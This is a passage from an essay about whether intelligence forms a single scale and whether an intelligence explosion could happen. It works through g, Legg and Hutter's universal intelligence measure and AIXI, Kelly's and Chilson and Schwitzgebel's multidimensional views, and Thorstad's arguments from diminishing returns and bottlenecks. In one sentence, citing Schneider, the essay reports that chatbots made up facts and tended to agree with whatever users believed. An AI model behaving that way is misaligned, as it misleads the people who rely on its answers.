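The best-known reply to Shalizi, *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, takes him to mean that scores correlate because test makers design the tests that way. If so, a test maker who set out to measure several independent abilities should find many correlations near or below zero. The challenge is reasonable, and Shalizi himself accepts that "pretty much any battery of tests" of mental abilities produces positive correlations. The correlations are therefore probably a fact about people, and not just about how psychologists write tests. But Thomson's model explains that fact without g. Shalizi's statistical points show that the correlations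 can't settle whether g is real, and he says himself that they don't disprove it. He rejects g because he thinks it fits badly with neuroscience and cognitive psychology.

Even if g is real, it gives little support to a single scale that runs from mice to superintelligence. Chalmers notes that correlations that hold among humans need not hold among other systems, and whether they hold among AI systems is a separate empirical question. IQ scores also compare people only with other people. The average is set at 100 and one standard deviation at 15 points, so a score shows how far a person is from the average. It doesn't measure how far they are from having no intelligence or the maximum possible.

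### A single number with a maximum

Legg and Hutter start from a different place. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they don't look for a common cause of good performance. They take a weighted total of the agent's performance in every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent. More exactly, it is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action from everything that has happened so far.
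- μ is an environment, which receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit, so simple environments count for more.
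- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the result, which Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. On an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but hardly anyone would call 58 the intelligent answer. Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward agents that expect simple patterns.

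A simplified version with two environments shows how the calculation works. Both are games adapted from examples in the paper. The first round is worth half a point, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on, so an agent cannot score more than 1 in either game. In Switch, the agent chooses "up" or "down" each round and gets that round's points if its choice differs from the previous one. The starting position is "down". In Coins, the agent gets the points if it correctly guesses how many heads will come up when two fair coins are tossed. The best guess is always one head, which is right half the time, while two heads is right a quarter of the time.

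Suppose the shortest description of Switch takes 2 bits and the shortest description of Coins takes 4. (Real descriptions would be much longer.) Switch then has a weight of 1/4 and Coins a weight of 1/16. An agent that always switches and always guesses two heads scores (1/4 × 1) + (1/16 × 0.25), or about 0.266. The last column of the table shows what happens if Coins has the shorter description instead.

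| Agent | Reward in Switch | Reward in Coins | Score if Switch takes 2 bits and Coins 4 | Score if Switch takes 4 bits and Coins 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always switches, guesses two heads | 1 | 0.25 | 0.266 | 0.125 |
| Switches at random, guesses one head | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.156 | 0.156 |
| Always switches, guesses one head | 1 | 0.5 | 0.281 | 0.188 |

The third agent comes first under either set of weights because it plays both games as well as anyone can. The other two agents change places when the weights change. The weights in the full measure can also change, because they depend on the length of a program, which depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter reply that changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits, and that this number is small for reasonable languages. But every extra bit halves a weight, so a small difference could still change the ranking of two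 agents that are good at different things.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a more basic objection. It supports the attempt to tie intelligence to performance in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor used to weight those environments. The measure also has a practical problem, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in every case. A usable test therefore has to approximate the measure, as Legg and Veness (2011) set out to do in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

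The measure also gives some rankings that may seem odd. Deep Blue would score very low because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. Legg and Hutter place it below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards, and they regard this as the right result for a measure of general intelligence.

Universal intelligence, like a decathlon score, ranks everyone and gives the distances a meaning, in this case expected reward, but it does not show that one ability lies behind the performances. It therefore supports the first two claims, if one accepts the weights, but not the third. It contradicts the fourth, because it is a single scale with an upper limit. In the toy example, no agent can score more than 0.281 under the first set of weights, however powerful its computer. On the full measure, the best possible agent is a theoretical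 one called AIXI, which considers every environment that might be producing its experiences, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer could run AIXI, but no other agent can exceed its score.

### Is there a top?

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, asks whether this maximum rules out an intelligence explosion. He begins with a world containing only games of tic-tac-toe. In that world intelligence is easy to define, the best strategies are easy to learn, and perfect play is the upper limit. Computers could become a million times faster without any intelligence explosion. Players who had reached the maximum could differ only in speed and in the information they had.

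Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end of the game. No practical computer can do this, so players could keep approaching perfection without reaching it. Hutter thinks there might be enough matter in the universe to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player.

He then shows how a change of scale can make a limited ability look unlimited. If perfect chess has a score of 1 and every score I is replaced with 1/(1 − I), scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become 10, 100 and 1,000, and the score for perfect play becomes infinite. Even a program that improved steadily until it played perfectly would produce a mathematical singularity on the new scale. In Ord's example from engineering, the average time between a system's mistakes goes to infinity as its share of correct answers rises to 100 per cent. Whether scores have an upper limit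 therefore depends on the scale, but no scale makes it possible to play better than perfectly.

Hutter leaves open the possibility of an explosion despite the maximum. The real world is far richer than chess, perhaps without limit, and he allows that a scale of intelligence for the real world might have no top. Even if the scale has a top, tiny differences near it could be decisive for survival or power, as a split second can decide a race, though he calls this analogy weak.

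Physics also limits intelligence. Thinking requires computation, which requires matter and energy. Hutter uses the word "computronium" for matter arranged into the best computer that physics allows. Once all the available matter is computronium, more computing power requires more matter, and nothing can spread outwards faster than light. Ord points out that our solar system has one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and that growth beyond it would be slow and cubic. If a civilisation expands in all directions at a constant speed, then after ten times as long it has a thousand times the volume to draw on. Any exponential growth eventually overtakes cubic growth.

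Even an ideal reasoner with plenty of computing power would fail at some problems. Ord's examples include chaotic systems, in which small errors grow rapidly. Suppose any error in the starting data for a weather forecast grows tenfold every five days. Measuring the atmosphere ten times more precisely gives only five more days of useful forecast, and the next five days require another tenfold improvement. Games can also be unbalanced. The best possible chess player, left with only a king, will lose to a competent amateur who has a king and a queen.

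An ideal reasoner would also have to do experiments, because intelligence can't make up for every missing fact. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and points to each in turn. You get each note you answer "yes" to, and the questioner keeps the rest. By the thirteenth note, any sensible person says "yes". But the questioner has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says "yes" to that one, so only someone not intelligent enough to have noticed the pattern might survive.

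Progress may well stall long before it reaches limits of this kind. Ord describes several lower ceilings, including a limited supply of matter and energy. Others come from the technology in use. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of the physical limits of computing, and the best possible neural network may use its chips inefficiently. Training data may lack information about some skills, especially those that people find hard to put into words. Limitations in the AI that starts the process may also end it early. Two intelligence explosions could therefore end at very different levels. Ord warns against assuming that an intelligence explosion must produce an omniscient or perfectly rational AI.

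### Room above the human level

Any of these ceilings would refute the argument for an intelligence explosion only if it were low. Chalmers needs ample room above the human level, but only enough steps to reach superintelligence, which might be a hundred or fewer. His argument holds whether or not the scale ends somewhere beyond that.

Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to the upper limit of intelligence. *Plenty of room above us* points out that human intelligence reflects constraints that don't apply to machines, such as the slow firing of neurons and the size of skull that can pass through the birth canal. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers adds that the space of possible computations is vast. McDermott had said it would be surprising if the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation were also the maximum possible, and Chalmers thinks it would be surprising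 if the two were even close.

Hutter leans towards the same view but is less sure. He raises the possibility that people are already near-optimal at achieving their goals, since behaviour that looked irrational has often turned out to make sense once somebody identified the right goal. If so, machines with enormous computing power would be more intelligent than us but still comprehensible. He doubts that people are near-optimal but says he can't rule it out.

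Chess gives some evidence that at least one ability can extend well beyond the best human level, even though a perfect strategy exists and sets an upper limit. Deep Blue narrowly beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Deep Rybka 3, rated about 500 points higher than Deep Blue, would be expected to take roughly 95 per cent of the points in a match against it.

This result from chess doesn't simply extend to whole minds. Chess ratings measure how far one player is above another. Chalmers's mouse-to-human standard for superintelligence requires comparing distances between very different minds, and no accepted scale measures those. There is a strong case that machines could be much better than people at many things, but the claim that they could surpass people by as much as people surpass mice depends much more on intuition.

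## The case that intelligence has many dimensions

Most people in the debate assume that a mouse and a superintelligence belong on one scale of intelligence, though there is no accepted way to measure the distance between them. Some critics instead think a mind is a collection of different abilities, so the question of which of two minds is more intelligent may have no answer.

### Kelly's five counter-claims

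The technology writer Kevin Kelly made this case to a wide audience in April 2017 in his essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He argued that the expectation of superhuman AI depends on five assumptions unsupported by evidence, and he countered each with a claim he thought had better support.

| Assumption | Kelly's counter-claim |
|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than us at an exponential rate | Intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept |
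| We will make AI into a general-purpose intelligence like our own | Humans do not have general-purpose minds, and neither will AIs |
| We can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will limit the emulation of human thinking in other materials |
| Intelligence can expand without limit | The dimensions of intelligence are not infinite |
| An exploding superintelligence can solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

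The last pair is about how much thinking can achieve without experiments, which affects the speed of an intelligence explosion more than it affects the scale.

Kelly compares the scale of intelligence to the old ladder of nature, with fish below reptiles, reptiles below mammals and humans at the top. Biologists now draw a branching tree instead, on which every living species has an equally long ancestry. He argues that if intelligence were one dimension, we should be able to rank eight very different animals, including a gorilla, an octopus, a parrot and a squirrel. We have many measures of particular abilities, but no single measure of intelligence that would rank them. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, far more than any person could, but it is much worse than us at other kinds of thinking.

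The test of ranking eight animals is better evidence than the evolutionary tree. Species with equally long ancestries can still differ in ability; cheetahs are faster than tortoises, for example. The test does show that very different minds are hard to rank, though most people would readily rank a gorilla above a worm.

Some of Kelly's other arguments are less damaging than they look. He points out that a computer can imitate any other only if it has unlimited memory and time, so a silicon machine may never think like a human at a useful speed. That gives reason to doubt that machines will think like us, but they might outperform us by thinking differently. He also asks whether humans might already be at the maximum, but his own example of the calculator shows that machines can exceed us in arithmetic.

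He wrote in 2017 that there was "zero evidence" of exponential growth in intelligence, by any measure, and that only the resources going into AI were growing exponentially. This is hard to reconcile with his first counter-claim, because if intelligence has no single measure, nobody can say whether its overall growth is exponential or slower.

Kelly expects "a Cambrian explosion rather than a nuclear explosion", with hundreds of new kinds of mind, most of them unlike ours. His list of possible minds includes one that can make a greater mind but goes no further, and one whose successors can make greater minds in turn, which is Good's machine. He grants that he could be wrong and that the chance of a singularity is above zero.

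### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a more careful case. They call a system generally intelligent to the extent that it can use information to reach many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment. This is close to Legg and Hutter's definition, but Legg and Hutter also weight the environments and add up the results, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel think every such weighting is arbitrary. Somebody could list all the types of mental task, decide how much each one counts, score a system on all of them and combine the scores. This "Model X" might give the system an intelligence of 3.56, but there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result. Legg and Hutter's weighting, which favors simple environments, would be another such model.

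Using people as the standard is still arbitrary. Humans learn language easily but find abstract logic hard, and almost all our plans would fail at the bottom of the sea. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, so they could be the standard instead. It is also unclear which human abilities should count. Identifying the objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but it may have little in common with solving verbal puzzles. A measure that excludes vision omits a large part of human cognition, but including vision means deciding how much it counts.

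If a real general ability lay behind all these performances, it would help to settle the weights. But the human general factor, g, is poor evidence that machines have such an ability. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in a piece on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, defends g as a measure of differences among people but calls it "completely irrelevant to AI". Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, and that this alone does not show that the models have reached human-level general intelligence.

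Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to have "strange intelligence", a mix of superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns that people find unfamiliar. Their main example is image classifiers. Engineers can make a classifier mislabel a picture by altering it too slightly for people to notice. Some critics took this as proof that classifiers understand nothing, but later experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues suggested that the classifiers were responding consistently to features of the images that people can't see. Optical illusions fool people too, and we don't treat that as proof that people lack intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a single result, whether an absurd mistake or a brilliant success, is weak evidence about a system's general ability.

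The philosopher Susan Schneider had already described much the same mixture in *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024), where she calls language models "savant systems" because they far exceed people in some respects and have serious deficits in others. A chatbot could write a ten-page paper in seconds, but it also made up facts and tended to agree with whatever the user believed. She contrasts savant systems with "strict AGI", a system that performs like a normal human across cognitive tasks. Developers would have to make a savant system worse at some things to turn it into a strict AGI, and they have no reason to do so. A savant system might therefore become superintelligent without passing through a humanlike stage, and anyone waiting for that stage as a warning would not get one.

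The AI researcher François Chollet instead measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* phrases this as "how quickly can you learn new skills?" Speed alone can be misleading, because a program may need only a few practice games to learn a new card game if its programmers built in the winning strategy. The formal definition in Chollet's 2019 paper therefore accounts for the system's initial knowledge and amount of experience, as well as the range of tasks and how much they differ from those it has encountered before.

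A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, doubts that everything we mean by intelligence reduces to this efficiency, but accepts that it is one sign of intelligence. That seems right, and it makes efficiency another dimension. Psychologists also distinguish crystallised intelligence, or accumulated knowledge and skill, from fluid intelligence, or flexible reasoning about new problems. A program that has mastered all of medicine but can learn nothing new has plenty of crystallised intelligence but no fluid intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no non-arbitrary way to weigh the two kinds against each other.

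### Three systems and three tasks

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, take tests in writing software, interpreting photographs and negotiating. A software company gives the three tests weights of 60, 20 and 20 per cent. A care home that wants a household robot gives them weights of 20, 50 and 30 per cent. A third system, C, then takes the same tests.

| System | Software | Photographs | Negotiation | Company's score | Care home's score |
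|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 50 | 72 | 53 |
| B | 50 | 80 | 60 | 58 | 68 |
| C | 95 | 85 | 70 | 88 | 82.5 |

The company ranks A above B, and the care home ranks B above A. Both weightings are reasonable, and nothing about the two systems makes one weighting the correct one. Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe this situation.

C is different because it beats both A and B on every test. It leads B by 45 points in software, 5 in photographs and 10 in negotiation, so it stays ahead overall whatever weights we choose. Stretching or squeezing the scale for any test would still leave C first on it. C is therefore better than A and B in a clear sense, even though its abilities have three dimensions and nobody has agreed how to combine them.

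Kelly wrongly concludes from "intelligence has many dimensions" that "'smarter than humans' is meaningless". The many dimensions show only that some pairs of minds have no definite order. If each mind is better at something, their ranking depends on how much weight each ability gets, but a mind that is better at everything ranks higher whatever the weights. Kelly himself relies on such a comparison when he predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better". That prediction may be true, but it couldn't be true or false if the comparison were meaningless.

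*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a 2017 blog post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy replying to Kelly, illustrates the point with baseball. A centre fielder has to run, throw, hit accurately, hit with power and judge which pitches to swing at. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than the post's author at all of these skills, and therefore vastly better at the position. The post adds that superintelligence could exist even if all five of Kelly's counter-claims were true, since it "only needs to outperform us". If machine intelligence does have many dimensions, machines will pass us gradually, in one dimension after another, rather than on a single date.

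Everyday comparisons don't require superiority in every respect. Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* gives the example "Mike Tyson is stronger than my grandmother". This sums up a number of facts, such as that Tyson would win at lifting both free weights and on a weight machine, without assuming any pure essence of strength. Such a summary is useful when the different feats tend to go together. Only test results can show whether the abilities of AI systems do.

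### Whose tasks count?

One reader of the Princeton post objected that we know which skills make a good centre fielder, but may not know which ones make up intelligence. This is a good objection, because C wins whatever the weights, but only on a particular list of tests. If someone adds a fourth test and A wins it, C no longer beats A at everything. Since Chilson and Schwitzgebel think there is no definitive list of goals and environments, they could say that the choice of tests is still arbitrary, even if the choice of weights no longer matters.

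An obvious way to measure intelligence is to list the tasks that matter to people. Chalmers reports an objection from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that any measure of intelligence devised by humans will be so centred on humans that it distorts what it is meant to measure. Chalmers answers that such a measure "will at least capture something that we humans care about", so an explosion on that measure would still be enormously important. He adds that the argument might also work with a less human-centred measure, and that Dennett gives no reason to reject any of the argument's premises.

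Chalmers's answer is enough for most purposes. Someone who wants to know whether machines will replace scientists can list what scientists do, and it doesn't matter that another species would list different abilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't object to a human standard that people use openly, and their own term "strange" means strange to us. But they warn that too narrow an idea of intelligence could lead people to overlook a highly capable system that thinks in an unfamiliar way. With a human-centred list, we can show that a machine is better than people at what people do, but we could badly underestimate what else it can do.

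### Better at everything?

Critics can accept all of this about system C and still doubt that anyone will build a machine that stands to humans as C stands to A and B. Kelly points out that after two hundred years of industrial machinery, machines as a group can beat any person at running, lifting and precision cutting, but no single machine can beat an average person at everything that person does. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think people will probably keep some advantages as long as our brains and AI systems are built differently. Schneider suggests that AI might remain poor at reasoning about consciousness, emotions or morality, though she also thinks a future system might outdo us in every respect.

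There may also be no point in building such a machine. In a debate with Chalmers, *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (Brockman 2019), Dennett compared many imagined AI projects to a bridge across the Atlantic. He thought engineers could build one, but that it would cost too much and be foolish. He wanted intelligent tools rather than artificial colleagues. Chalmers replied that companies and armies will have strong incentives to let AI systems act for themselves. Those incentives are a reason to expect more autonomous machines, but not necessarily machines that are better than us at everything.

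Beating people at every task is a demanding standard. Suppose a machine has a 99 per cent chance of beating people at any given task, and its results on different tasks are independent. Its chance of winning at all of 100 tasks is about 37 per cent, and at all of 1,000 tasks about one in 23,000. If success at one task makes success at others more likely, the chance is much higher, but on a long enough list even a very capable machine will probably lose at least once.

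However, the usual definition of superintelligence requires superiority only in *virtually* all domains of interest, so being worse in a few may hardly matter. Suppose a fourth system, D, scores 95 in software, 95 in photographs and 55 in negotiation. B is still 5 points better at negotiation, but it has the higher overall score only if negotiation counts for more than 75 per cent of the total. Almost anyone would call D more capable. Unlike the comparison with C, this one depends on the size of the gaps, so it is only as reliable as the tests' units. Even so, if a machine were better than every scientist at research, being unable to fold a shirt would do little to limit its effect on science.

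### No free lunch

Another reason Kelly expects lasting gaps is that all design involves trade-offs. A mind like a Swiss army knife would do many things fairly well but none very well. Other critics cite Wolpert and Macready's "no free lunch" theorems, according to which whatever an algorithm gains on one class of problems it loses on another. In a 2017 essay against the intelligence explosion, Chollet concluded from this that general intelligence does not exist.

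The theorems average over every possible problem and give each the same weight. Coin tosses show why this equal weighting matters. If all eight possible sequences of three tosses are equally likely, someone who has seen two heads can't do better than chance at guessing the third toss. Two of the eight sequences begin with two heads, and one of these ends in heads and the other in tails, so either guess is right half the time. Likewise, even after a thousand heads in a row, the next toss is as likely to be tails as heads. When every sequence is equally likely, no method of prediction is better than any other, because earlier tosses provide no information about later ones.

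Our world has patterns, and some methods are better at finding them. Yudkowsky explains this in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) with Laplace's rule of succession, which is for a coin whose bias we don't know. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the next toss this probability of heads:

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule gives a 5/6 chance of heads, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it gives about 2/3. The rule adapts to any steady bias, and if the coin turns out to be fair, it soon settles near one half and loses very little. A rule that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance works well only for coins with about that bias. A person is more general than either rule. Given the sequence HTTHTTHTT, a person would see the pattern and predict every later toss, whereas Laplace's rule would only settle towards a one-third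 chance of heads.

Yudkowsky concludes that we can put methods in a rough order of generality for the world we live in, though not for all conceivable worlds. He thinks human intelligence is more general than an octopus's in the same way, and that this is why people have walked on the Moon. This answers Chollet's use of the theorems, but it doesn't justify the full scale, since Yudkowsky claims only an informal order between widely separated points and gives no distances between them.

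Some critics accept that the theorems prove little by themselves but defend a broader principle. An essay in the newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, first published in 2017, compares superintelligence to an organism that is fitter than every other species in every environment. It would have to be hardier than a tardigrade, multiply faster than bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. We can define such a creature, but none could exist. The essay argues that the same is true of minds, because adapting a brain or a neural network to one task makes it worse at others. In a later update, the author still considered true superintelligence impossible, but accepted that single AI agents now do well at many tasks and expected human-equivalent general AI within a lifetime.

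The comparison with organisms sets the standard too high. The superorganism has to beat every specialist at its speciality, but a superintelligence has to beat only humans, who are not specialists at most things. A general machine could lose to a chess program at chess and to a calculator at arithmetic and still be better than any person at both. It could also use the chess program and the calculator. Yudkowsky sees little practical difference between one agent and a hundred that act together coherently, so a well-coordinated collection of specialists might be enough to beat humans.

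Trade-offs also become unavoidable only when a design is already close to the best possible. A reader of the newsletter pointed out that humans are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems, and that humans may still be far from the point where every gain requires a loss. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* raises the possibility that generalising might be very hard even across the limited range of environments that matter to us. That would be a more serious obstacle to superintelligence, but it doesn't follow from the no-free-lunch theorems. Anyone arguing for it would need separate evidence that a mind cannot be much more general than ours.

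## The case against sustained explosive growth

Unlike critics who say that intelligence has many dimensions, the philosopher David Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He denies that anyone has good evidence for the explosive growth that is supposed to follow, so defenders of the intelligence explosion can't answer him just by finding a better definition of intelligence.

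### How much growth the hypothesis needs

Thorstad takes his definition of a singularity hypothesis from a 2012 anthology. It is the claim that a specified quantity will grow at an accelerating rate and that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. The quantity he considers is the general intelligence of self-improving machines. The discontinuity would come when machines are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and humanity's fate depends on them.

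Ordinary exponential growth may be too slow for an intelligence explosion. A thousandfold rise in intelligence would take almost 350 years at 2 per cent a year, and 20 years even if intelligence doubled every two years. Most defenders of the idea therefore assume something closer to Bostrom's hyperbolic model, in which the same rise takes about 18 months.

An intelligence explosion also requires rapid growth to last. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and under a well-known model from 1960, continued hyperbolic growth would have made it infinite by 2026. Instead growth slowed, and Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Today's rapid growth in AI might level off in the same way.

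He concludes that the hypothesis is an extraordinary claim, meaning one that is unlikely before we look at the evidence. Its defenders need strong evidence, and it isn't enough to show that explosive growth is possible or that a few considerations suggest it.

Some readers think Thorstad exaggerates how extraordinary the claim is. In a comment on Harris's (2024) *Summary* of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, Jaime Sevilla of the research group Epoch AI argued that accelerating growth has been the norm for most of human history. Thorstad answered that history shows moves from slower to faster kinds of growth, none of which was itself accelerating. The economist Michael Kremer's work, which Ord describes, supports Sevilla. Kremer found that over the last million years the human population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size, which is hyperbolic growth. This makes another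 acceleration less surprising than Thorstad suggests. But the curve flattened in the twentieth century, and it measures population rather than intelligence.

Another commenter complained that Thorstad doesn't say what evidence would satisfy him, short of an actual explosion. But he gives some indication in the paper, where he asks for a plausible measure of intelligence that has risen exponentially, and for reasons to think that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing their successors.

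### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it. The first fish are easy to catch, and the rest are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs. In the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

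His most relevant figure comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. The reading-group slides *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find* set out their measure:

Research productivity = a product's yearly growth rate / the number of scientists working to improve it

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measured research productivity for single products because totals for a whole economy could mislead. If the number of products grows as fast as the number of scientists, the number of scientists per product stays the same, and research on each product may be as productive as ever. But research on chips did become less productive. Chip capacity kept doubling about every two years only because companies put in far more research.

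AI researchers might escape one cause of the decline, since they can master a large stock of existing knowledge more easily than people can. Thorstad thinks the main cause would remain, because the easy discoveries have already been made and those left are harder for any researcher, human or AI.

However, diminishing returns can slow a feedback loop without stopping it, as Bloom's own figure shows. Chip capacity had time to double 21 or 22 times between 1971 and 2014. If the research needed for a doubling rose eighteen-fold over that period, each doubling took about 14 per cent more research than the one before. Suppose that machines do all the research, and that doubling chip capacity doubles the amount they do in a year. If one doubling takes two years, the next needs 1.14 times as much research but has twice the workforce, so it takes 1.14 years. The next two take about 0.65 and 0.37 years.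 Progress accelerates even though each doubling needs more research than the last. It would keep a steady pace if each doubling needed twice as much research as the one before, and slow down if each needed more.

Sevilla argued more generally on the forum that standard economic models with strong diminishing returns still predict hyperbolic growth if AI can do most useful work and its owners can turn output into more AI workers. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also find, in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, that automating research can offset diminishing returns. Thorstad replied in the comments on Harris's summary that "of course" diminishing returns are not a decisive obstacle, since one can always assume growth strong enough to overcome them. He had listed them as one reason for doubt, which a good argument could outweigh.

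The example also assumes that twice as much computing power means twice as much research. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to recent sceptics, make a similar assumption about the number of AI researchers. A reader objected that these researchers would be identical copies, like a company staffed by clones of one talented engineer, Ava, who would all share her blind spots. Kirk-Giannini answered that copies of Ava could retrain and develop new ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring people must hire weaker and weaker candidates. The reader accepted that the first few copies would add a lot, but expected diminishing returns after that.

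Based on the chip figures, the loop speeds up as long as doubling the number of machines raises their research output by more than 14 per cent, so the copies don't need to be nearly as good as new colleagues. In a field where ideas run out faster, doubling the machines would have to raise output by more.

### Bottlenecks and physical limits

A process with many parts can be only as fast as its slowest parts allow. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which 90 go on programming and analysis and 10 on an experiment that nobody can hurry. If AI does the programming and analysis ten times faster, the project takes 9 + 10 = 19 days, so it is only 5.3 times faster overall. If AI does them a hundred times faster, the project takes 10.9 days. Even if they take no time at all, the experiment still takes 10 days, so the project can never be more than ten times faster. In general, when a tenth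 of the time is fixed and the rest goes s times faster:

Overall speed-up = 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/s)

Thorstad makes this point about algorithms and extends it to the whole process of self-improvement. Better hardware requires mines, factories, equipment and power stations. Some of that work may go faster, but he finds it implausible that all of it could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

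A commenter on Harris's summary replied that the inputs to AI can replace one another. Developers who run short of data can look for algorithms that need less of it, or use computing power to generate more. This weakens Thorstad's argument, because the experiment in the example takes 10 days only if nobody finds a way to shorten it or do without it. But substitution would have to work for every slow step to defeat the argument.

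A tenfold limit on the speed of research would stop the cycle from getting shorter for ever, but it would still allow very fast progress. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold every year as algorithms improve. If ideas got no harder to find, research at ten times the speed would fit ten years of these gains into one, cutting the computing power needed by a factor of about 59,000.

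Physical limits also slow growth, and Thorstad again uses chips as his example. The smallest transistors are about ten times as wide as an atom. Packing more of them into a circuit takes more energy, which can overheat the circuit, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. He reports that many forecasters expect Moore's law to end this decade and that most of the others think it has already ended.

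So far, AI developers have found ways round these limits. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar still improves about 1.5-fold a year and that spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold. Combined with the threefold gain from algorithms, this means effective computing power grows about 11-fold a year, which they round down to ten. Most of this growth doesn't depend on smaller transistors. But spending can't keep growing at that rate for long, since it would multiply more than nine thousand times in a decade. Physical limits are a strong reason to expect an intelligence explosion to end, but a much weaker reason to expect it to end before machines are far more capable than people.

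### Exponential inputs and linear outputs

If intelligence grew in proportion to computing power, exponential growth in intelligence would only require present trends in computing to continue. Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who surveyed chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In all five, people used exponentially more computing power over time, but performance improved only linearly.

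He adds that the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. Anyone who accepts that figure has to explain what "intelligence" means here, and why more of it should make machines proportionately better at designing other machines.

In chess, though, a steady rise in Elo rating is exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent:

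Odds = 10^(rating gain / 400)

Suppose that each doubling of computing power adds 60 points to a program's rating.

| Doublings | Computing power | Rating gain | Odds of beating the original program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 60 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 5 | 32 times | 300 | 5.6 to 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 600 | 32 to 1 |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 |

According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), the AI researcher Toby Walsh argued against the singularity on the grounds that growth that looks exponential on one measure may look linear on another, such as a logarithmic scale.

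Changing the scale answers only part of Thorstad's argument. A million times more computing power raises the odds of winning to only a thousand to one, so playing strength, measured by those odds, grows roughly with the square root of computing power. It would grow in proportion to computing power only if every doubling added about 120 rating points. Outputs can therefore grow more slowly than inputs on either scale.

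But a loop can accelerate even if its outputs grow less than proportionally to its inputs. In the table, each doubling of computing power improves the odds by about 41 per cent. Research may not respond to computing power as chess does, but if each doubling improved research output by as much, that would be well above the 14 per cent needed in the chip example.

The Elo reply doesn't apply to weather forecasting, where a day is a natural unit. But progress there is slow partly because the atmosphere is chaotic, so the slow pace is weaker evidence of how fast the forecaster's ability is growing.

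### The evidence from Turing and from chips

Thorstad doesn't think the main philosophical arguments for an explosion are strong enough to overcome these doubts. Chalmers's support for the proportionality thesis rests largely on the example of Turing, a single observation from the early days of computing.

Thorstad also thinks the example confuses intelligence with skill at design. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was, and they did not design computers. Chalmers could drop intelligence and make the argument about design ability alone, but the example would then fit even less well, because it isn't clear that the machines Turing designed could design anything themselves, or that the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person was small. These objections remove the best-known support for the proportionality thesis but don't show that it is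 false.

Bostrom gives more reasons, which Thorstad sorts into groups. Some are plausible improvements, such as refining the first brain emulation, reading the Library of Congress or adding hardware. Thorstad expects gains like these but sees no reason to think they would add up to superintelligence. He notes that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and it has "only taken us so far".

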